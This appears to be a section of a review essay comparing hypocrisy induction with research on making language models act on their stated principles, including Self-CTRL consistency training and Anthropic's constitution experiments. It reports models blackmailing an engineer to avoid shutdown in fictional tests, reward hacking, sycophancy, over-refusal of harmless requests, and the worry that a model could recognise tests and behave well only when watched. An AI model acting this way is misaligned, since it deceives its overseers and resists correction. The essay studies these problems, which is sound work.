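### Agents that noticed the contradiction

Two other teams used language models as the participants in dissonance experiments. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, built simulated people from Llama 3 70B, with separate modules for emotions and self-reflection, and put them through the one-dollar experiment. At first the three groups rated the boring task about equally badly. The agents acknowledged the dissonance in their written thoughts but did nothing to relieve it, and lying made them more dissatisfied with the task.

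The researchers then changed the prompts to let the agents choose actions that would relieve the dissonance. They also added a rule that an activity is worth doing only if it is meaningful or pays appropriately. After these changes, agents with all the modules gave the task an average rating of −3.8 if they had not lied, −0.4 if they had lied for $1 and −2.4 if they had lied for $20. The groups ranked in the same order as in Festinger and Carlsmith's results, although every rating was still negative. Among agents without the self-reflection module, ratings differed little between the groups.

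In Festinger's theory, dissonance drives people to resolve a contradiction, but these agents could describe one without anything pushing them to resolve it. So if hypocrisy induction gets a model to admit that it has fallen short, the admission is weak evidence that the model will do better.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. When the model only played a participant, it rated the task at 1.15 after a $5 payment and 1.33 after $200, so the smaller payment did not produce the higher rating. The researchers then had the model list the character's attitudes and beliefs, look for conflicts and choose a way to resolve them, as in Festinger's theory. The ratings changed to 0.92 after $5 and 0.09 after $200, in line with the human pattern. Prompting can evidently produce dissonance-like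 behavior when it spells out the theory. The prompt also stated that people usually rationalize what they have done instead of reversing it, and the researchers had to plant memories, such as that $5 is a very small amount.

These simulations don't refute Lehr and colleagues, who used a different model, did not have it play a character, and varied choice instead of payment. One unplanned result from early trials is closer to hypocrisy. Characters who reflected on their personal values just before a task that conflicted with those values changed their attitudes more, as Blanton's students did after hearing that they were compassionate. Hypocrisy induction, however, is meant to avoid attitude change.

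### A model's own mistakes in its context

Reminding people of a lapse is supposed to motivate them to do better, but a language model continues patterns, so the same reminder may lead it to repeat the lapse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with arithmetic. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share of them were wrong.

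By turn 100, models were somewhat less accurate than at the start even when the artificial history contained no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models could keep going for more turns, but the planted errors affected them at least as much.

The researchers explain the effect by the way models learn. Much of the training rewards predicting the most likely continuation, and a text with many errors is likely to contain more. An invented example shows how strong this can be. Suppose that 95% of such texts come from careful writers, who make an error in 2% of their answers, and 5% from careless writers, who make one in 40%. Before seeing any answers, a good predictor expects an error about 4% of the time. If two of the first five answers are wrong, the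 probability that the writer is careless rises from 5% to about 83%, and the chance of an error on the next answer becomes

0.83 × 0.40 + 0.17 × 0.02 ≈ 0.34

The predictor has no incentive to be accurate and continues the text in character. A reminder step that fills the context with a model's past lapses could therefore lead to more of them, because the model would be continuing a conversation in which the assistant ignores its principles.

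*Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a similar effect on harder problems. It compares how often models solved each problem with and without earlier mistakes in the context. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two rates was 0.30 after two mistaken turns and about zero after ten, so by then the model's original success rate on a problem no longer predicted whether it could still solve it. After two mistaken turns, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though on a different set of problems.

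A reminder may not always backfire. Sinha and colleagues found that the planted errors did not affect thinking models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such a model can recalculate the sum and ignore what came before. That may help less with questions about values, which often have no single right answer. Written reasoning also lowered agreement in three of the four models that Rakshit and colleagues tested.

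The form of the reminder probably matters too. A bare transcript of lapses gives the model a pattern of lapsing to continue. But people also write a great deal about admitting a fault and then doing better, so a model that has just described its lapses as failures might go on to improve. Experiments with arithmetic or science questions can't show which pattern a model would follow when the lapse concerns a principle.

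### The untested procedure

No one seems to have published an experiment that puts a language model through both steps of hypocrisy induction. The closest work is a proposal by Kocielnik and colleagues to give models feedback about earlier mismatches between their self-reports and their behavior, to see whether reasoning models can close the gap.

The 2 × 2 design would suit such a test. Some models would write an appeal for a principle, such as admitting uncertainty, and some would see real replies in which they had failed to follow it. All would then answer new questions that test whether they follow the principle. If models mainly continue the patterns they are shown, those that see only their lapses should do worse than those that go through neither step. An extra group could see the same lapses attributed to another model. A person has no reason to feel hypocritical about a stranger's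 failures, so if this group changed just as much, the result would have little to do with hypocrisy.

Even a successful test would leave a large difference in memory between models and people. Eitel and Friend could telephone their students two months later because the students remembered the session. A model starting a new conversation has no record of the old one unless someone adds it to the context. Without that record, most of the models Kocielnik and colleagues tested no longer behaved as they had described themselves.

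## Training language models to act on their stated principles (2025–2026)

Unlike a prompt, training changes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the effect can carry over to new conversations. In 2026, researchers at MIT trained a model so that its stated rules and its answers to requests would agree. Their method has the same goal as hypocrisy induction but works almost entirely differently.

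### Two kinds of consistency

Researchers use the term "consistency training" for two things. One is training a model to give the same answer when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. Suppose one user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and another asks the same question but adds that she thinks the answer is 14. The correct answer is 7 in both cases, and a model that agrees with the second user is sycophantic. Developers can correct this by recording the model's answer to the plain question and training it to give that answer to both users.

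The other kind of training makes a model's statements about its conduct match its conduct. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for more training of both kinds. It calls agreement between ordinary answers "instance-level" consistency and agreement between a model's self-description and its behavior "meta-level" consistency. Only meta-level consistency resembles the aim of hypocrisy induction, because a model that answers two versions of an arithmetic question differently is unreliable but has not broken a principle it endorsed.

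### How Self-CTRL works

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to be consistent in the meta-level sense. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method has four steps:

1. The model states a rule for a class of requests, such as those that could invoke stereotypes. In two or three sentences, it describes what it will not write, what it will write and under what conditions.
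2. In a separate conversation, the model answers a request from that class. It cannot see the rule while answering, and it could not see the answer while stating the rule.
3. A panel of judges reads both and scores how well the answer follows the rule, from 0 to 1.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers, high-scoring rules or both more likely.

The judges are eight copies of Llama. Four are instructed to favor a school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, and four to reject one. They should disagree more about a vague rule like "be respectful" than about a precise one, so averaging their scores should reward precision.

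The score can rise in two ways. Behavior training changes the answers to fit the rule, and explanation training changes the rule to fit the answers. Each has a loss, a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L(behavior) = −E[φ × log p(answer | request)]

L(explanation) = −E[φ × log p(rule | question about the rule)]

Here φ is the judges' score, p is the probability that the model produces that answer or rule, and E is the average over many sampled pairs. The researchers can also combine the two losses with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

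L = λ × L(behavior) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation)

The experiments trained only the answers with λ = 1, only the rules with λ = 0, and an even mix of the two with λ = 0.5.

An invented example shows a single update of behavior training. The researchers hold one rule fixed, namely the one the model is most likely to state, and sample four answers to the same request. (In the actual experiment they sampled eight.) The judges score the answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.6. Subtracting the average gives

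0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3

0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3

The update makes the first answer less likely, the second slightly less likely, and the last two more likely. The usual version of this method also divides the four differences by the standard deviation of the scores, here about 0.31, which changes their size but not their signs. If all four answers had scored 0.9, every difference would be zero and the scores would not change the model.

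A model could become perfectly consistent by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. To prevent this, the researchers added another judge that penalizes refusals the rule does not call for, and mixed in ordinary training on following instructions. When they trained only the model's claims or only its behavior, they also added a penalty that kept the other close to where it started.

They first tested the idea on a task that needs no judges. They trained Llama to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, but told it the probabilities for only 50. They then used explanation training on 40 of the other coins, scoring each stated probability by how well it predicted the model's own flips. If Llama produced 70 heads in 100 flips, for example, stating 0.7 would score −0.61 per flip and stating 0.5 would score −0.69.

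On the 10 coins left out of this training, the R² between the model's stated probabilities and the share of heads in its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the 40 training coins did about as well (0.62). So a model can get better at describing its own behavior without being given the correct description, at least when the description is a single number.

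### What changed after training

The main experiment used SpecEval, a set of requests that test whether models follow written principles. The researchers sorted 46 principles into ten categories and trained on 756 requests from eight of them. The judges' scores rose on 84 new requests from those eight categories, and also on two principles and two whole categories (hate speech and vulnerable audiences) left out of training.

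Higher scores from the judges used in training are weak evidence, because the model may have learned only how to score well with those judges. The researchers therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, use each stated rule to write new requests, some that Llama should refuse and some that it should answer if the rule was accurate. They also used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and a sample of 300 harmless ones.

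| Training | Refused when its rule called for it | Failures on HarmBench | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15.0% | 1–3% |
| Explanation (λ = 0) | 92% | Somewhat below 15% | 3% |
| Mixed (λ = 0.5) | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behavior (λ = 1) | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

The two main results, the rise from 36% to 92% and the fall from 15.0% to 0.5%, come from different versions of the training. Explanation training made the rules more accurate, behavior training made the answers safer, and the mixed version achieved most of both improvements. Pres and colleagues describe the increase in unnecessary refusals as small, but a model that refuses one harmless request in ten would annoy many users. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points of the original.

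Behavior training is the version closest to hypocrisy induction, because it keeps the principle and changes the conduct. Yet another test raises doubts about whether it made Llama follow its stated rules. Gemini predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the relevant rule. The researchers report how much of the possible improvement the rule provided:

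gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Before training, reading the rule slightly lowered the accuracy of Gemini's predictions, from 73% to about 71% (a gain of −0.09). After explanation training, reading the rule raised accuracy from 73% to about 95% (a gain of 0.81). After behavior training, it lowered accuracy from 78.5% to about 72% (a gain of −0.29).

The researchers' explanation is that Llama's original rules were vague, so training it to satisfy them pushed it toward generally cautious behavior, which Gemini could predict without any rule. To support this, they point to a comparison group, another copy of Llama trained on whether it would endorse its own answers, without showing the judges any stated rule. On the requests that Gemini wrote from the rules, this copy did slightly better than the one with behavior training. The comparison group serves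 the same purpose as the advocacy-only and reminder-only conditions in experiments on people, and its result suggests that comparing Llama's stated rules with its behavior may not have been what improved that behavior.

The evidence comes mostly from one small model and a single random seed. When the researchers repeated the work with Qwen3 8B, behavior and mixed training again made the model safer, but its rules became only slightly better at predicting its refusals. Qwen complied with almost everything at the start, so a vague rule and a precise one fitted its behavior equally well, and training did little to favor the precise one. The researchers did not test whether the rules hold up against people trying to get around them, and they expect the method to miss rare behavior.

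### Lowering the principle

A model can also become consistent by giving up its stated principle. In one example Pres and colleagues published, a user asks for help screening university applicants for "cultural fit", including whether minority candidates might struggle with the program's traditional values. The untrained model said it would not promote discrimination, then offered to do the screening. None of the eight judges thought the answer followed the rule.

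After behavior training, the model refused. After explanation training, it still agreed to help, so the applicants were no better off. The contradiction was gone because the model's rule for such requests now prohibited only things like instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the exact addresses of public figures. All eight judges approved.

In another example, a user asks for a policy that gives an AI assistant final control over a company's priorities. After explanation training, the model was still willing to write the policy, but its rule about human control of AI had become a rule about hacking credit card systems and describing suicide methods. All eight judges again accepted the rule, although their instructions were to reject any rule on a different topic from the request.

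Some of the rise to 92% probably came from Gemini writing requests that were easier to refuse. A rule that mentions only extreme requests is easy to keep, because Llama already refused most of them. Gemini used one such rule to write a request for the steps needed to engineer a deadly virus.

A rule that sets a low standard but describes the model accurately still has some value to an auditor. It shows that the model does not guard against discrimination, which could not be seen from the original rule. But the model behaves no better, like those of Fried's participants who dealt with their lapses by deciding that recycling mattered less.

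Behavior training avoids this problem by keeping the rule fixed, but it does so whether the rule is good or bad. Suppose the rule in the invented example had been to agree with users whatever the facts. The two answers that scored 0.9 would then be the most flattering ones, and the same arithmetic would make them more likely. φ does not measure whether a principle is worth following, so a model with bad principles would learn to follow them more reliably.

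Research on consistency training that rewards agreement between a model's outputs suggests that it can make some faults worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of several faults, then applied seven methods of this kind. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. But they usually made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12–42% of training runs reduced it.

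Their theory explains how selecting for consistency can have opposite effects. Suppose that a model gives a sycophantic answer 60% of the time, and a method samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the method keeps one unless all three are honest, which happens with probability

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

If sycophantic answers always score lower, it keeps one only when all three are sycophantic, which has a probability of 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. Training on the selected answers would increase sycophancy in the first case and reduce it in the second.

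Africa and Mani found that training on the model's own outputs, even without selecting among them, accounted for much of the reduction in unstable faults, and that selection and self-revision contributed to the increase in sycophancy. They did not study stated principles, so their results apply to Self-CTRL only by analogy.

### Objections to training for consistency

The position paper by Pres and colleagues addresses the objection that the method only moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to define what counts as consistent. They reply that checking whether two outputs agree is easier than writing the right output, and that language models can do much of the checking. This is plausible for arithmetic but less convincing for principles, given that a panel of eight judges accepted a rule about credit cards as an account of human control over AI.

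Another objection is that models will achieve consistency trivially, such as by never committing to anything. The proposed remedy is to combine consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or to keep the model close to its earlier behavior. Self-CTRL does both. Even so, in early attempts Llama tended to give "be safe" as its principle in every situation, and the researchers had to redesign the question, the categories and the panel to get more specific answers.

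Consistency may also make a model too rigid. Pres and colleagues leave this question open, but argue that predictable behavior may be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses. They also respond to the objection that building structure into models by hand has often worked less well than using more data, saying that they constrain only the model's behavior, not its architecture.

The most serious objection is about safety. A model might learn to describe itself consistently across many situations by developing a stable representation of what it is and how people train and test it, which could help it recognize a test and behave well only while someone is watching. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee, and might report an intention to deceive. But this assumes that the training worked. If a model had instead learned to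 satisfy the judges without being honest, its statements and behavior would also match whenever anyone checked. Pres and colleagues accept that separate tests for deception are still necessary.

### Hypocrisy induction and Self-CTRL compared

| Element | Hypocrisy induction | Self-CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A person publicly urges others to do what she already favors | A model states a rule in reply to a standard question, with no audience |
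| Evidence of a lapse | She recalls her own failures | Judges compare the rule with a separate answer |
| What drives change | Discomfort, or noticing a departure from a norm | A numerical update that makes high-scoring text more likely |
| What gives way | The behavior, if the procedure works, but possibly the attitude | Whichever side the researchers train |
| What preserves the change | The person's memory and habits | The model's parameters |

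In hypocrisy induction, the speech expresses a view that the person already held, so confronting her with it reminds her of her own convictions. Llama's stated rule may be only a plausible reply to a question about rules. If so, holding Llama to the rule enforces a statement that didn't reflect an existing conviction.

The largest difference is in the reminder step. A swimmer who has signed the flyer has to confront her own long showers. In Self-CTRL, copies of Llama see the rule and the answer side by side when they act as judges, but the model in training never does, so it has no occasion to recognize a lapse, and the method does not require it to. The dispute between Aronson's account and the norm account has no counterpart here because the researchers wrote the formula that drives the change.

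Both procedures have to keep the stated principle from changing. The signed flyer helped do this for the swimmers, and a penalty on changes to the rule does it in behavior training. Without that penalty, the easiest way to remove a contradiction may be to change the words instead of the behavior, which the researchers deliberately allow in explanation training. They can choose which one changes by setting a single number, λ, whereas psychologists can only try to influence this.

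Other work suggests that training can create something with effects like those of a self-image. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions were written as if by someone who believed herself capable, incapable, lovable and so on. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were later about three to six times as likely as those trained on the "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously got right, although the training had nothing to do with such questions.

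This fits the idea behind Aronson's account, that a belief about oneself affects behavior in many areas. But the models' judgments about other people shifted too, and reactions attributed to a man called Sam had at least about three quarters of the effect of reactions in the model's own voice. The training seems to have changed how the models described both themselves and people in general. Wu and colleagues also did not create a conflict between a belief and an action, so their experiment did not test dissonance.

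### Teaching the reasons

Self-CTRL starts from the principles a model states, but developers can also write the principles themselves and train a model to act on them. Anthropic does this with a constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of training carry over to new situations.

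They tested models in fictional scenarios where a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the average rate of such actions by Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's older models, in three tests.

| Additional training | Unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
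| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of the right action had little effect. Examples that explained the choice worked much better. So did examples of the model advising users who faced a dilemma themselves, even though these least resembled the tests. The advice data was also much smaller, at about 3 million tokens (word fragments) compared with roughly 30 million for the examples of resisting temptation.

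After learning to tell others how to behave well, the model behaved better itself, which resembles the effect of the advocacy step in hypocrisy induction. Claude produced the training data by drafting each reply and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The content of the advice evidently mattered far more than the act of giving it. The model also received no reminder of its own failures, so the experiment does not test the effect of hypocrisy.

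Training directly on situations like the tests could also bring the measured rate of misbehavior close to zero without a similar improvement in a broader audit, which made the remaining problems harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

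Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one series of experiments, a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they were first trained on.

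A model might learn to recite a constitution without acting on it, which would widen the gap between what it says and what it does. The evidence on this is mixed. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, so the knowledge extended to their behavior. But they gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned what Claude is supposed to value better than they had learned to present those values as their own.

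Later work at Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the earlier successes are not yet typical, though it is consistent with the finding that some training carries over much better than other training. Kutasov and colleagues had cautioned that their tests covered a limited number of situations and that the methods might work less well on more capable models.

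Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That makes it harder to check whether a principle a model cites influenced its decision. A method like Self-CTRL compares only a stated rule with a visible answer, so it would not detect cases where the two agree for an unrelated reason.

### Side effects of training a value

Closing one gap may also change other behavior unintentionally. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to express each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy, privacy and, for comparison, deception. They took pairs of replies from existing training data in which only one reply expressed the value, and trained the model to prefer that one. They then also prompted the model to express the value.

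In models already trained as assistants, the prompt increased expression of the chosen value far more than training on that value did. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo expressed the value in 2.8% of its essays and other texts at first, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. Training on a value therefore does not guarantee that a model will express it unprompted, although more intensive training might have had a larger effect.

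The values also brought others with them. Models trained and prompted for honesty often expressed respect and transparency too, and those trained for justice often expressed fairness. These side effects seem harmless, but others were less so:

- Models became more likely to refuse harmful requests when the value was empathy, honesty or legality, but less likely when it was creativity. Creativity weakened refusals even more than deception or violence did.
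- Every value, including honesty, made the models express more empathy and validate users' feelings and opinions more. Arora and colleagues regard this as a step toward sycophancy.

When the value is honesty, the side effect works against it, because a model that readily validates its users may be less likely to tell them they are wrong. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the side effect.

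Some of the effect may come from the training data rather than the values. Another language model labeled the values each reply expressed, and human annotators confirmed its empathy labels in only 38% of the examples they checked. Conversational replies that express any value may also tend to be warm. Training the same models on equally warm replies that do not express the chosen value would help separate the effect of warmth from that of the value.
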